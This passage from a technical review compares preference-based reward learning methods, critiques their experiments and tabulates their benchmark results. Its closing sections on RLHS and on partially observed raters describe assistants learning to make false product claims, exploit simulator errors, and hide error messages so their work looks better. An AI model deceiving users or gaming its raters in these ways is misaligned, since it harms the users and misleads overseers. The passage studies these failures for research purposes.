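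This shows that HPL can work even when the two datasets don't match. It is weaker evidence that the prior over futures is responsible for HPL's advantage. A more direct test would train HPL's auto-encoder on the rated clips alone, so that it averaged over futures with the wrong probabilities. If the explanation from the gambling example is right, that version should lose most of its advantage. The paper compares HPL only with other methods, which differ from it in several ways at once.

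### What the ablations rule out

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to measure how much that part contributes. The most useful one here varies the window length k on the four Meta-World tasks, with ten seeds each. At k = 0, the reward network gets no information about the future, but the rest of the method is unchanged. Success rates generally rose as k increased from 0, then fluctuated or fell once the window became too long. Since only the window changed, a bigger network or longer training can't explain the improvement, and information about the next few steps seems to help, at least on these tasks.

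HPL also averages 20 rewards for each label, and averaging several models often improves predictions by itself. To test whether this explained HPL's gain, Gao and colleagues trained 5 or 20 Markovian reward models from different starting weights and averaged their outputs. These ensembles still did worse than HPL, so averaging alone doesn't explain the gain. However, Gao and colleagues used a plain average, whereas Tu and colleagues got better policies by normalising each model's rewards before averaging them. A Markovian ensemble of that kind would have been a stronger baseline.

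The remaining ablations varied the amount of data on Meta-World. HPL outperformed the Markovian reward in almost every configuration, with 1,000 to 10,000 unlabelled clips and up to 1,000 rated pairs, so its lead doesn't depend on a particular dataset size.

These results don't establish that HPL gets its advantage from the unlabelled data. More unlabelled data helps every method, because the policy trains on it too. If HPL learned something extra from it, its lead should widen as the amount of data grows, but the paper claims only that HPL remains ahead.

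### Whether HPL describes raters better

HPL is motivated by the claim that people judge a clip by its outcome. The Meta-World results can't support this claim, because a script labelled the preference pairs by adding up the true rewards in each clip, as the Markovian model assumes.

HPL's small lead on Meta-World, and the benefit of a longer window there, must therefore have another source. Looking a few steps ahead may make the reward easier to learn from. If the arm reaches for a drawer handle and pulls it open three steps later, the averaged reward can credit the reach. This would speed up policy training whether or not raters care about outcomes.

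The same mechanism could explain HPL's higher scores on the locomotion and Adroit tasks, where people did rate the clips. Those scores also fit the claim about human judgement, but we need the mechanism to explain the Meta-World results anyway. The window ablation might have helped to separate the two explanations, but it covered only the scripted tasks.

Even on the locomotion tasks, the default five-step window rarely reaches the end of a clip. A longer window would test the claim more directly, but performance on Meta-World had already become unstable as the window grew.

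A better experiment would give the same clips two sets of labels, one from people and one from a script that adds up rewards. A larger lead for HPL under the human labels would suggest that it captures something about how people judge. Uni-RLHF, a public collection of ratings for standard offline benchmarks, already has both kinds of labels. Another option is to use a script that picks whichever clip ends better. HPL should then have a clear advantage if its window is long enough to include the ending.

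### Later results on the same tasks

The public record of the HPL paper has one version, dated 5 July 2024, and lists no journal or conference. Later work on other methods gives some idea of how HPL's scores compare.

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DPR*, took nearly the opposite approach to HPL. Their reward depends on a single state and action, and its training doesn't use the sum over a clip at all. It relies on a diffusion model, a network that learns to predict the random noise mixed into its input. For a state and action with added noise ε, the model makes a prediction $\hat\epsilon$, and the quality of the match becomes a score between 0 and 1:

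$$D(s,a)=\exp\left(-\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(s,a)\rVert^2\right).$$

Training raises this score, D, for every step in a preferred clip and lowers it for every step in a rejected one. The reward is −log(1 − D), averaged over ten noise levels. A conditional version, C-DPR, makes one prediction as if the step came from a preferred clip and another as if it came from a rejected clip. Its score is the match value for the first prediction divided by the sum of the match values for both.

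This method assigns credit crudely, because a blunder in a good clip counts as a good step unless similar blunders also appear in rejected clips. Yet C-DPR scored higher than HPL on seven of the eight datasets that the two papers share. The table also includes the ordinary Markovian reward from each paper and the IQL baseline that Tu and colleagues compared with their combined method. All five columns use IQL.

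| Dataset | HPL | Markovian, HPL paper | C-DPR | Markovian, DPR paper | IQL baseline for the combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 83.0 | 64.3 | 86.1 | 91.7 | 87.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 104.0 | 86.3 | 99.3 | 81.7 | 94.3 |
| Walker2D, medium-replay | 64.1 | 69.5 | 76.0 | 69.6 | 67.3 |
| Walker2D, medium-expert | 108.9 | 90.8 | 112.0 | 109.0 | 109.4 |
| Pen, human | 70.9 | 14.1 | 88.3 | 57.2 | 99.8 |
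| Pen, cloned | 33.1 | 13.8 | 70.4 | 57.7 | 93.7 |
| Hammer, human | 4.3 | 0.2 | 6.6 | 1.2 | 11.8 |
| Hammer, cloned | 0.3 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 11.4 |
| Average | 58.6 | 42.4 | 67.9 | 58.9 | 71.9 |

The ordinary Markovian reward in the DPR paper matches HPL's average, and the baseline in the last column is well above that average. Most of the 16-point gap between HPL and its own Markovian baseline could therefore exist because HPL's baseline is unusually weak.

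The comparison isn't fair, though. The later papers used crowd-sourced labels from Uni-RLHF, with 2,000 pairs per dataset in the locomotion experiments, while HPL had 100 to 500 pairs rated by different people. HPL might also have scored higher with the Uni-RLHF labels.

The number of rated pairs may matter less than it seems. When Pang and colleagues retrained their models on 50 randomly chosen pairs, C-DPR averaged 98.8 on the four locomotion datasets in the table, compared with 90.0 for HPL. With only two pairs, the unconditional version scored 109.1 on Walker2D medium-expert, slightly more than HPL scored with 100 pairs. If two pairs are enough to reach that score, the dataset is a poor test for telling a good reward model from a mediocre one.

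Labels also can't explain the spread on Pen human. Pang and colleagues used the crowd-sourced labels and IQL, as did Tu and colleagues, but their baselines scored 57.2 and 99.8 respectively. The choice of offline algorithm matters even more. With the same kind of Markovian reward, Pang and colleagues got 57.2 from IQL, 15.4 from a second algorithm and −3.2 from a third. HPL's 57-point lead on this dataset is about as large as the differences that other parts of the pipeline can produce.

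A direct comparison would run HPL with the same labels, network sizes and IQL settings as these methods. Tu et al. and Pang et al. both cite HPL but leave it out of their main results. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) tested six Meta-World tasks, but HPL was not among its baselines, which were imitation, a Markovian reward with IQL and a method that learns the policy directly from comparisons. It also labelled 64-step clips by how far their actions fell short of those of a policy that always succeeds. HPL's Meta-World labels came from summed rewards, so the two sets of success rates aren't comparable.

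## Other ways to let the whole trajectory shape a step's reward

The hindsight preference model makes later events an input to the reward. Researchers have also used later events to change how much a step counts in a comparison, provide an extra training target, inform the rater's judgement, or condition the policy directly. A step's score means something different in each approach.

### Weighting steps by the rest of the clip

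Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, keep later events out of the reward but use them to decide how much each step counts. Their segment score is

$$R_\psi(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t(\sigma_{1:H})\;r_\psi(\sigma_{1:t}).$$

The clip first passes through a transformer with a causal mask, so the reward at step t depends only on steps 1 to t. A second attention layer, which has no mask, compares each step with all earlier and later steps and produces weights $w_t$ that add up to 1. The score is the average of the rewards, weighted by $w_t$.

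The preference loss then changes each reward in proportion to its weight. In the gambling example, one gradient step with equal credit put the gamble's reward 1.0 above the safe action's. With weights of 0.1 on the first action and 0.9 on the last, the gap would be 0.1. The ranking would still be wrong, but most of the credit would go to the state that the gamble led to.

Kim and colleagues drop the weights when they train the policy. To label a recorded step, they feed the most recent steps into the model and use only the reward $r_\psi$. The comparisons barely constrain the reward of a step with a low weight, but the policy is trained on that reward in full. If the weight is 0.05, raising the reward by 10 raises the segment's score by only 0.5, but the policy receives all 10.

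For the experiments, the researchers made the comparisons themselves, trained the policy with IQL, and did eight runs per dataset. One baseline was an LSTM, a recurrent network that also uses the past but weights every step equally. The AntMaze tasks, where a four-legged robot walks through a maze to a goal, were the hardest.

| Average over four datasets | True rewards | Markovian | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
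|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 58.79 | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 |
| Hopper and Walker2D | 84.37 | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 |
| Robot-arm manipulation | 78.56 | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 |

Preference Transformer's lead on the locomotion tasks comes largely from Hopper medium-replay, where the Markovian baseline did far worse than in Gao and colleagues' reimplementation. Without this dataset, the lead over the Markovian reward shrinks from 21 points to 4. The AntMaze result is stronger, since Preference Transformer scored highest of the learned rewards on all four mazes. The LSTM's low average on AntMaze suggests that the weights matter as well as the history, though the two networks also differ in other ways.

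History helps with some tasks. Kim and colleagues used 300 comparisons to train the hopping robot to do double backflips, which a Markovian reward failed to teach. A single state doesn't show how many rotations the robot has completed.

It's less clear that the weights capture how people judge. In two AntMaze clips, they peaked at sensible moments, when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. But Preference Transformer also did well when a script labelled the pairs by summing true rewards, which counts every step equally. Kim and colleagues suspect that using the history makes the reward easier to learn from. Gao and colleagues' Meta-World results raised the same doubt about the weights.

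### Spreading the return by a world model's attention

Hindsight PRIOR, the method of Verma and Metcalf, keeps the ordinary Markovian reward and the ordinary sum. Later events enter through a second loss, which uses a transformer trained to predict the next state from the steps so far. After a clip has ended, its steps go through this world model. The attention weights $\alpha_t$ measure how much each step contributes to the prediction of the state that follows the clip. The method then pulls each reward towards its share of the predicted total:

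$$R_\psi(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}r_\psi(s_t,a_t),\qquad L=L_{\text{pref}}+\frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(r_\psi(s_t,a_t)-\alpha_t R_\psi(\sigma)\big)^2.$$

Here $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual cross-entropy and λ sets the strength of the pull.

This narrows the choice between rewards with equal totals. Suppose the world model gives the handle grip a weight of 0.25 and the carrying step 0.75. The clip's total is 2, so the targets are 0.5 and 1.5. The original rewards, −1 and 3, have a mean squared error of 2.25. Moving 13 points to the grip or 10 points to the carrying step, as in the earlier table, raises the error to 132.25 in both cases.

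The best fit to the new loss is still wrong, because it gives the awkward grip a positive reward. Attention weights can't be negative, so every target in a clip has the same sign as the total. A blunder that strongly affects what follows can get the largest positive target in a good clip, and only comparisons with other clips can correct this.

Verma and Metcalf tested Hindsight PRIOR online, collecting new comparisons as the policy improved. A script labelled the comparisons using the true returns. The scores below are averages over tasks and five seeds, normalised against a policy trained on the true rewards. Hindsight PRIOR extends PEBBLE, a preference-learning algorithm. SURF also extends PEBBLE, adding automatically generated labels.

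| | Hindsight PRIOR | PEBBLE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World success | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DeepMind Control return | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

On a window-opening task, Hindsight PRIOR with 20% of its labels flipped also beat PEBBLE with perfect labels.

The ablations suggest that the attention weights carry useful information. When Verma and Metcalf gave every step an equal share of the return, the method did about as well as PEBBLE. That makes sense if the ordinary loss already tends to produce flat rewards. Another version made the reward network sensitive to the environment's dynamics without spreading the return across steps. It beat PEBBLE but not Hindsight PRIOR.

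With a very large λ, the agent learned nothing. A reward of zero everywhere minimizes the second loss, so only the comparisons provide information about what is good.

### Why predictive importance need not be causal

A step can help predict the future without causing it. When the robot carries a cup by its rim, the cup may tilt before the tea spills. The tilt predicts the spill at least as well as the grip does, so the world model can put most of its weight on the tilt, even though a different grip would have prevented both.

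A real cause can also get no weight. If the robot grips the rim in every recording, the grip doesn't help distinguish one future from another, so the network can treat its effect as a constant.

The problem is worse for simulated robots because their current state usually contains everything needed to predict the next one. A perfect world model could therefore put all its attention on the last step of the clip, so any weight on earlier steps reflects how this particular network makes its predictions. A causal measure would change one action, rerun the simulation and compare the outcomes.

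Even if a state has a causal effect on the future state, it might not matter to a rater. Someone judging whether the tea arrived may not care where the robot's other arm ended up. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that people may value different states than the world model picks out. They found significant overlap between the highlighted states and the task in qualitative examples, but didn't compare the weights with what human raters looked at. The performance gain is good evidence that these weights help training, but much weaker evidence about why they help.

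### Judging decisions against the best policy

The methods so far assume that a rater combines rewards earned within the clip. In the regret model of Knox and colleagues, raters instead judge how far each action falls short of the best available one. The score adds up advantages under the optimal policy:

$$R(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}A^*(s_t,a_t),\qquad A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s).$$

An optimal action has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one. Regret is the sum with its sign reversed.

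If transitions are deterministic and there is no discount, the values of the intermediate states cancel:

$$R(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{\text{end}})-V^*(s_{\text{start}}).$$

The score therefore includes what could happen after the clip ends. Suppose each move on a grid gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. A clip of two moves towards the goal and a clip of two moves away from it both total −2, so the ordinary model predicts that raters split evenly between them. The clips' regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of raters choose the clip that moves towards the goal.

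Knox and colleagues tested this by asking people to compare clips of a delivery van on a grid. Participants first learned the costs and practised driving. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 50 participants and 1,812 comparisons. The regret model had a cross-entropy of 0.57 on held-out comparisons, against 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.69 for always predicting 50%. This improvement is modest. When comparisons were scarce, though, rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often.

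The van's moves had no random effects, so the experiment can't show whether people ignore luck. The two formulas above differ when chance is involved. The full regret model scores the gamble with prizes of +1 and −1 at −0.8 whether it wins or loses, while the deterministic formula scores a win at +1 and a loss at −1. Knox and colleagues note that the deterministic version seems to fit raters who judge outcomes, and the studies of outcome bias suggest that many people do.

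### When an advantage is used as a reward

Most training pipelines fit a function of the state and action whose sum over steps predicts raters' choices, then treat it as a reward. If raters judge by regret, the best-fitting function is the optimal advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when an algorithm then maximises the sum of this advantage.

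With the exact advantage, the mistake is harmless. The invented task with actions L and R shows why:

| | True reward | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 0 |
| Good move after L | 10 | 0 |
| Bad move after L | 0 | −10 |
| R | 0 | −8 |
| Move after R | 2 | 0 |
| Best total after L | 10 | 0 |
| Total after R | 2 | −8 |

L scores 8 points higher than R in both columns. The highest advantage in every state is 0, so the best possible total from any state is also 0. An agent reaches it by always choosing an action that scores 0, whatever the discount factor.

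This is potential shaping with Φ equal to the optimal value V*. The advantage already accounts for future rewards, but the double counting that can spoil averaged rewards is harmless here, because the advantage assumes the best later actions and the shaping subtracts the same amount from every action in the later state. Using the advantage as the reward also makes learning easier, because the immediate score contains everything the agent needs. In 100 small tasks, Knox and colleagues found that Q-learning improved faster with learned advantages than with the true reward.

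A learned advantage has errors, though, and its overall level is arbitrary, like that of any reward learned from equal-length clips. If the scores are too high, a loop back to the same state can have a positive total, so without a discount the agent never finishes. If every loop has a negative total, the agent ends the episode even in tasks where it should keep going.

Knox and colleagues measured the effect by comparing two uses of the same learned function in 1,080 runs on 90 grid worlds. One agent maximised the sum of the scores, and the other took the highest-scoring action in each state. Their performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the highest total score around any loop predicted which agent would do better.

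They found that letting clips continue after an episode ends, with the agent staying in the final state for zero reward, brings the scores close to the right level but doesn't remove the error entirely. Gao and colleagues instead impose a level with the ReLU they added for the hopping and walking robots.

Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem, because a constant can't change which action scores highest. It also removes the need for a second round of reinforcement learning. But it is only right if the scores are advantages. In the invented task, an agent that used the true rewards as scores would score L and R equally.

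Knox and colleagues use the same idea to reinterpret how developers fine-tune chatbots on human comparisons. Each rated clip is a single reply, and training maximises that reply's score without counting later turns, as if γ were 0. Ignoring the rest of the conversation needs a justification if the score is a reward, but the method is correct if the score is an advantage, because the rater has already taken the later turns into account. The code is identical in both cases. It is unclear whether raters can foresee where a reply will lead, and the van drivers had far more preparation for that than someone reading an unfamiliar conversation.

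### Judging by how the current policy would continue

The regret model asks a lot of raters, because they need some idea of the best policy. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, assume instead that raters extrapolate from the behaviour they are watching. Their segment score is

$$R(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\gamma^{t-1}r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^{H-1}\hat Q^{\pi}(s_H,a_H),$$

where π is the policy that produced the clip and $\hat Q^{\pi}$ is the rater's imperfect estimate of what it will earn from the last step onwards. This places the model between summed rewards and regret. It includes the future after the clip but doesn't assume that the agent will act optimally.

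Two one-step clips of the invented task show the difference. The agent chooses L in one and R in the other. The agent makes the good move after L only 10% of the time, and there is no discount.

| What the rater judges | Score of L | Score of R | Chance that the rater prefers L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards within the clip | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| How the current policy would continue | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| Regret | 0 | −8 | 99.97% |

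The middle row has the same flaw as an averaged reward with all its credit moved back, since the agent's current lack of skill counts against L. SP3O can recover because it collects new comparisons as the policy changes. Once the agent makes the good move more than 20% of the time, raters should start to prefer L.

The method trains no reward model. It collects several votes on each pair, converts the share of votes into a difference in score by inverting the logistic function, and updates the policy directly. Assmus and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the error in estimating the policy's average segment score is at most

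$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{H\log(2/\delta)}{N}}+\gamma^{H-1}\nu,$$

where N is the number of steps shown to raters and ν is the largest error in a rater's forecast. Longer clips reduce the influence of the forecast, but fewer of them fit into the same viewing time. With γ = 0.99, even a 50-step clip leaves 61% of the forecast error in place.

On three simulated robots, with 100 seeds per result, SP3O did better than three other methods without reward models when episodes were longest. This held for at least one of three clip lengths on each robot, but choosing the best length after seeing the results favours SP3O. The raters were also simulated, with 50 votes per pair. Their forecast was the discounted reward that the recording actually went on to earn, so the raters were given the foresight that the model assumes people have.

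A second experiment trained a language model to produce less toxic text. A classifier compared sentences by their own toxicity, without forecasting what would follow. SP3O beat one competitor and performed about as well as the other, but the result provides little evidence about its account of human judgement.

### Conditioning the policy instead of the reward

*Beyond Reward* removes step scores. Its method, Offline Preference-guided Policy Optimization (OPPO), compresses each recorded trajectory into a code z and trains a policy π(a | s, z) to reproduce the behaviour that z describes. Raters' comparisons of trajectories then help find a code z* for the behaviour they want, and the policy receives z* when it runs.

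OPPO learns z* with a triplet loss, which in its usual form is

$$\max\big(0,\;\lVert z^*-z^{+}\rVert^2-\lVert z^*-z^{-}\rVert^2+m\big).$$

The codes $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ belong to the preferred and rejected trajectories, and $m$ is a margin. Training moves $z^*$ closer to the preferred code until the gap exceeds the margin. In effect, a trajectory's score is $-\lVert z-z^*\rVert^2$. The loss also trains the encoder, so the codes come to reflect what raters care about.

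Later events have their effect through the code, which summarises the whole trajectory. The method doesn't divide the score among steps, so an arbitrary split of reward can't cause errors in a later algorithm. Credit assignment is still a problem, though, because if most preferred trajectories share an unnecessary detour, training does little to steer the policy away from it.

### Three questions about each method

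The methods differ in whether a step's score depends on the future, whether they average over possible futures, and whether they produce a reward that someone can inspect.

| Method | Does a step's score depend on the future? | Is the future averaged out? | Is there a reward to inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight preference model | Yes, on the next k steps | Yes, with odds learned from unlabelled recordings | Yes |
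| Preference Transformer | Only in training, through the weights | Only implicitly, over the rated clips | Yes, given the recent history |
| Hindsight PRIOR | Only in training, through the targets | Only implicitly, over the rated clips | Yes |
| Regret model | Yes, through optimal values | Yes, by the rater | An advantage, or a reward at extra cost |
| SP3O | Only at the last step of a clip | Yes, by the rater | No |
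| OPPO | Steps have no score | No | No |

Implicit averaging relies on the odds of different futures in the rated clips, and neither Preference Transformer nor Hindsight PRIOR can use unlabelled recordings to correct those odds. Hindsight PRIOR partly avoids this problem when it keeps collecting comparisons from the current policy. The regret model and SP3O leave the averaging to people, who may be poor at it. Only the hindsight preference model estimates the odds separately. This is its clearest advantage in principle, but its main benchmarks barely tested it.

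An explicit reward lets a developer check a case, such as gripping the handle and then setting the cup down, before any policy trains on it. With OPPO or SP3O, the developer has to run the policy and watch. An advantage is harder to interpret than a reward because its level is uncertain and it mixes what the rater values with how the environment works. Knox and colleagues can recover a reward from regret-based comparisons, but their method must re-estimate the optimal values whenever the candidate reward changes. They make this practical on small grids by reusing a set of policies computed in advance. Their later paper describes this re-estimation as an open research challenge for tasks as complex as conversation.

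## Showing raters simulated outcomes before they judge

The regret model and SP3O leave raters to predict what happens after a clip ends. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead shows them a simulated outcome. It applies this method to chatbots that give advice, because the consequences of advice usually come after the conversation. A customer can say immediately whether a shopping assistant seemed helpful, but finds out only later whether the vacuum cleaner it recommended is cordless.

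In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers fine-tune a chatbot on human comparisons. Raters usually give *immediate feedback*, before anyone knows the consequences. In *Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation* (RLHS), they see a simulated consequence before giving *hindsight feedback*.

### From a conversation to a label

In the main experiments, the customer is also a language model, Llama-3.1-70B. The assistant is a smaller model, either Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B. The assistant's instructions list the features of three products. The customer's instructions name one essential feature and sometimes ask for the lowest price, but they don't reveal which products have the feature. Each comparison takes four steps:

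1. The customer asks the assistants of two shops about their products.
2. In each shop, the customer buys one of the three products or nothing.
3. The system reveals whether each purchase has the essential feature.
4. The customer says which shop gave better service.

Immediate feedback leaves out the third step. Liang and colleagues call the version above *partial hindsight* because customers learn only about the products they bought. With *oracle hindsight*, they get the full information.

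The outcome affects training only through the label. The reward model still takes only the conversation as input, whereas the hindsight preference model takes the future as an input too. Fitting the reward model to many labels already averages over outcomes, so a separate averaging stage is unnecessary.

For example, suppose an assistant says that a vacuum cleaner is cordless although the listing doesn't specify this, and 40% of vacuum cleaners with such listings are cordless. A suitable purchase has a utility of +1 and an unsuitable one −1. The other shop's assistant admits that it doesn't know, so the customer buys nothing there, which has a utility of 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the customer prefers the confident assistant 73% of the time after a suitable purchase and 27% of the time after an unsuitable one. Overall, the confident assistant wins 45% of comparisons, so the reward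 model learns to score its answer 0.19 lower than the cautious assistant's, which is close to the true difference in average utility, 0.2.

Each label still reflects a single outcome, including any luck, and raters may blame an assistant for bad luck because of outcome bias. The reward model needs to train on enough similar conversations for good and bad luck to average out.

### Why immediate feedback rewards high expectations

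Liang and colleagues showed human participants a pair of conversations much like this example. A customer needs a cordless vacuum cleaner. The first shop's assistant says none of its three products is cordless, so the customer buys nothing. The second shop's assistant says two are cordless, and the customer buys one for $282.

Suppose the second assistant was wrong. Before the customer finds out, the second shop seems to offer +1 and the first 0, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 73% of raters prefer the second. Once the vacuum cleaner arrives with a cord, the second shop's value falls to −1 and the predicted share falls to 27%. Immediate feedback therefore rewards the false claim, while hindsight feedback penalises it.

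A rating given before the outcome measures what the customer expects. An assistant can raise expectations by helping the customer choose well or by making a product sound better than it is. False praise is often easier, because it works even when the shop has nothing suitable. Liang and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, under which a measure tends to become less reliable once people or programs optimise for it.

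They define two values to separate expectations from results. Let z be the user's state of mind at the end of the conversation, and let t count the steps after it. In simplified notation, the *foresight value* and *hindsight value* over N steps are

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{\hat p(\cdot\mid z)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

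The foresight value uses the user's predictions, $\hat p$, while the hindsight value uses the real environment, p. The user's actions depend on z in both cases, so the assistant can influence both values. It can raise the hindsight value only by getting the user to act differently, but it can raise the foresight value just by changing what the user expects.

### How far ahead the rater has to see

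Some consequences take longer to appear than any simulation can cover. Liang and colleagues bound the resulting error when comparing two assistants. If every reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the difference in their value over N steps is within

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

of the true difference. This is the most that the missing steps can contribute.

The bound assumes that the rater sees real outcomes, but a simulator adds its own error. If its expected reward can be wrong by up to ε at each step, the error in the estimated difference between two assistants can grow by as much as 2ε(γ + γ² + … + γᴺ). The table uses a discount factor of 0.9, a reward range of 1 and an invented ε of 0.1.

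| Steps shown, N | Error from missing steps | Error from the simulator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 0 | 9.00 |
| 20 | 1.09 | 1.58 | 2.68 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 1.79 | 1.84 |

At N = 0, the bound is useless because two assistants can't differ by more than 9 anyway. By N = 50, nearly all the remaining error comes from the simulator. An extra simulated step lowers the bound as long as ε is less than half the reward range, so even a fairly poor simulator can help in the worst case.

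Liang and colleagues also translate their bound into choice probabilities. If two conversations differ in value by 1, a rater with unlimited hindsight would choose the better one 73% of the time. With 50 real steps, the probability must be between 72% and 74%, but with 20 it can be anywhere from 48% to 89%.

The paper describes ordinary RLHF as the case N = 0, but this leaves out the most important part of its argument. Raters who see no outcomes still guess at them, and the assistant can influence the guess. The bound covers only the missing steps, so it doesn't show how much damage that influence does. It also has little bearing on the shopping task, where a single purchase determines the whole utility.

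### Results with simulated customers

For the shopping task, Liang and colleagues trained each assistant on 10,000 comparisons and tested it on 1,200 scenarios. True utility was −1 for buying a product without the essential feature, 0 for no purchase and 1 for buying a suitable product. If the customer also wanted a low price, the utility of a suitable purchase was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

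The experiments used two training algorithms. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) has the assistant write new replies and makes those with high rewards more likely. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the assistant on the rated pairs without a separate reward model. The results below are for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
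|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so a score of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers must have bought a product without the feature they needed, yet their satisfaction was almost perfect. The harm was greater with PPO than with DPO, probably because PPO keeps generating new replies, which gives it more chances to find ones that earn high ratings without helping.

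Hindsight feedback removed most of this harm, but a utility of 0.18 is still modest. An assistant that persuaded everyone to buy nothing would score 0. The best possible score depends on how often a shop has a suitable product. The environment describes each feature as present, absent or unspecified. If these are equally common and an unspecified feature counts as absent, about 70% of shops have something suitable. A perfect adviser would then score about 0.70, and a customer who bought at random would score −0.33, ignoring price.

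The effects extended beyond shopping. On HaluEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model can recognise made-up information, Llama-3-8B classified 57% of question-answering examples correctly before this training, 50% after training with immediate feedback and 58% after training with hindsight. On summaries, the corresponding figures were 58%, 51% and 60%. Hindsight training thus mostly prevented a drop in accuracy, with only small gains over the original model. The published version of *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that hindsight also improved on ordinary RLHF in restaurant recommendations and online course advice.

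### Results with people

Simulated customers may be easier to fool than real ones, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. Half used a Llama-3-8B assistant trained by DPO with immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained by DPO with partial hindsight. Participants chose questions from a menu, read the assistant's answers and decided whether to buy. They then rated the service, found out whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could also return the product, which the study counted as regret.

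| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row is the best evidence for their argument. Participants rated the two assistants almost equally before learning the outcome, although one led them to much worse purchases. A company that collected ratings only at the end of a chat could not have told which assistant was worse.

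The study covered only ten scenarios, and the answers were written in advance, so participants who asked the same question in the same condition read the same answer. The reported p-value for utility, 4 × 10⁻⁸, matches a test that treats all 200 participants as independent, so it overstates our confidence that the result applies to other products. The direction of the effect is still convincing because utility was higher with hindsight in most scenarios. The assistant trained with immediate feedback gave false information in eight of the ten scenarios, while the one trained with hindsight gave none.

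Another study checked whether the simulated customer judges like a person. In ten training scenarios, with 30 people each, Llama-3.1-70B preferred the same shop as the majority every time, and it made the same purchasing decisions in 95% of cases. But ten scenarios are a fairly weak test for a model that labelled thousands of pairs, because even a true agreement rate of 74% would produce ten matches about 5% of the time.

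### Whether an inaccurate simulator is good enough

Liang and colleagues claim that hindsight helps even when an imperfect model simulates it. To support this, they replaced the simulator, Llama-3.1-70B, with the assistant's own much smaller model (third row of the table of simulated results). Utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, a small change given the reported uncertainties of 0.025 and 0.041.

The 0.12 result suggests only that a weak model of the customer is good enough when the simulator has the correct product facts. A simulated outcome includes what the customer buys and whether the product has the essential feature. A smaller model may be worse at predicting the purchase, but in the method as Liang and colleagues describe it, the system provides the truth about the product, which each scenario fixes in advance. They don't report a version in which the simulator had the wrong product facts,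 so the result doesn't suggest that a weak model of the world would also be good enough.

Whether the simulator's errors are random or systematic also matters, because the assistant can learn to exploit systematic errors. Suppose two simulators each initially confirm 10% of an assistant's false claims. The first makes these errors at random, so every kind of false claim has an average utility of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8, and training discourages them all. The second confirms every false claim about battery life and no other false claims. False claims about battery life then have a utility of +1, so training teaches the assistant to make more of them.

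A simulator that only reads the conversation could easily have this problem, because it might treat the assistant's claims as facts. Using the assistant's own model as the simulator adds another risk. If the model has wrongly learned that a vacuum cleaner is cordless, the assistant may say so and the simulation may then confirm it. Hindsight can correct a claim only if the simulator has some independent access to the truth.

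In the shopping task, raters could also catch many false claims without simulation, by reading the product listing. The experiments don't include raters who see the listing but no outcome, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from seeing consequences and how much from learning the facts. Hindsight is still worth studying because, as Liang and colleagues point out, real users often can't see a chatbot's instructions, and even well-informed raters can miss long-term consequences.

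### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses a related problem, in which raters see only part of what an assistant does. It proves that training on their feedback can lead to deceptive and overjustifying behaviour. A coding assistant might hide an error message so that its work looks better, or waste time producing evidence that its work is good.

The proposed remedy is to include the rater's limited view in the model of their choices. If a rater can't distinguish a clean run from one with a hidden error, the rating shouldn't count as evidence that the error was harmless. In small experiments, modelling the limited view could improve performance. Doing so requires knowing what the rater saw and what they assumed about the rest, and the paper acknowledges major conceptual difficulties.

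Liang and colleagues distinguish this from mistaken predictions. A customer can read everything the assistant writes and still misjudge how the purchase will turn out. Also, the value of the interaction is settled by the time it ends in the earlier analysis, whereas in Liang and colleagues' shopping task it depends on what the customer does next.

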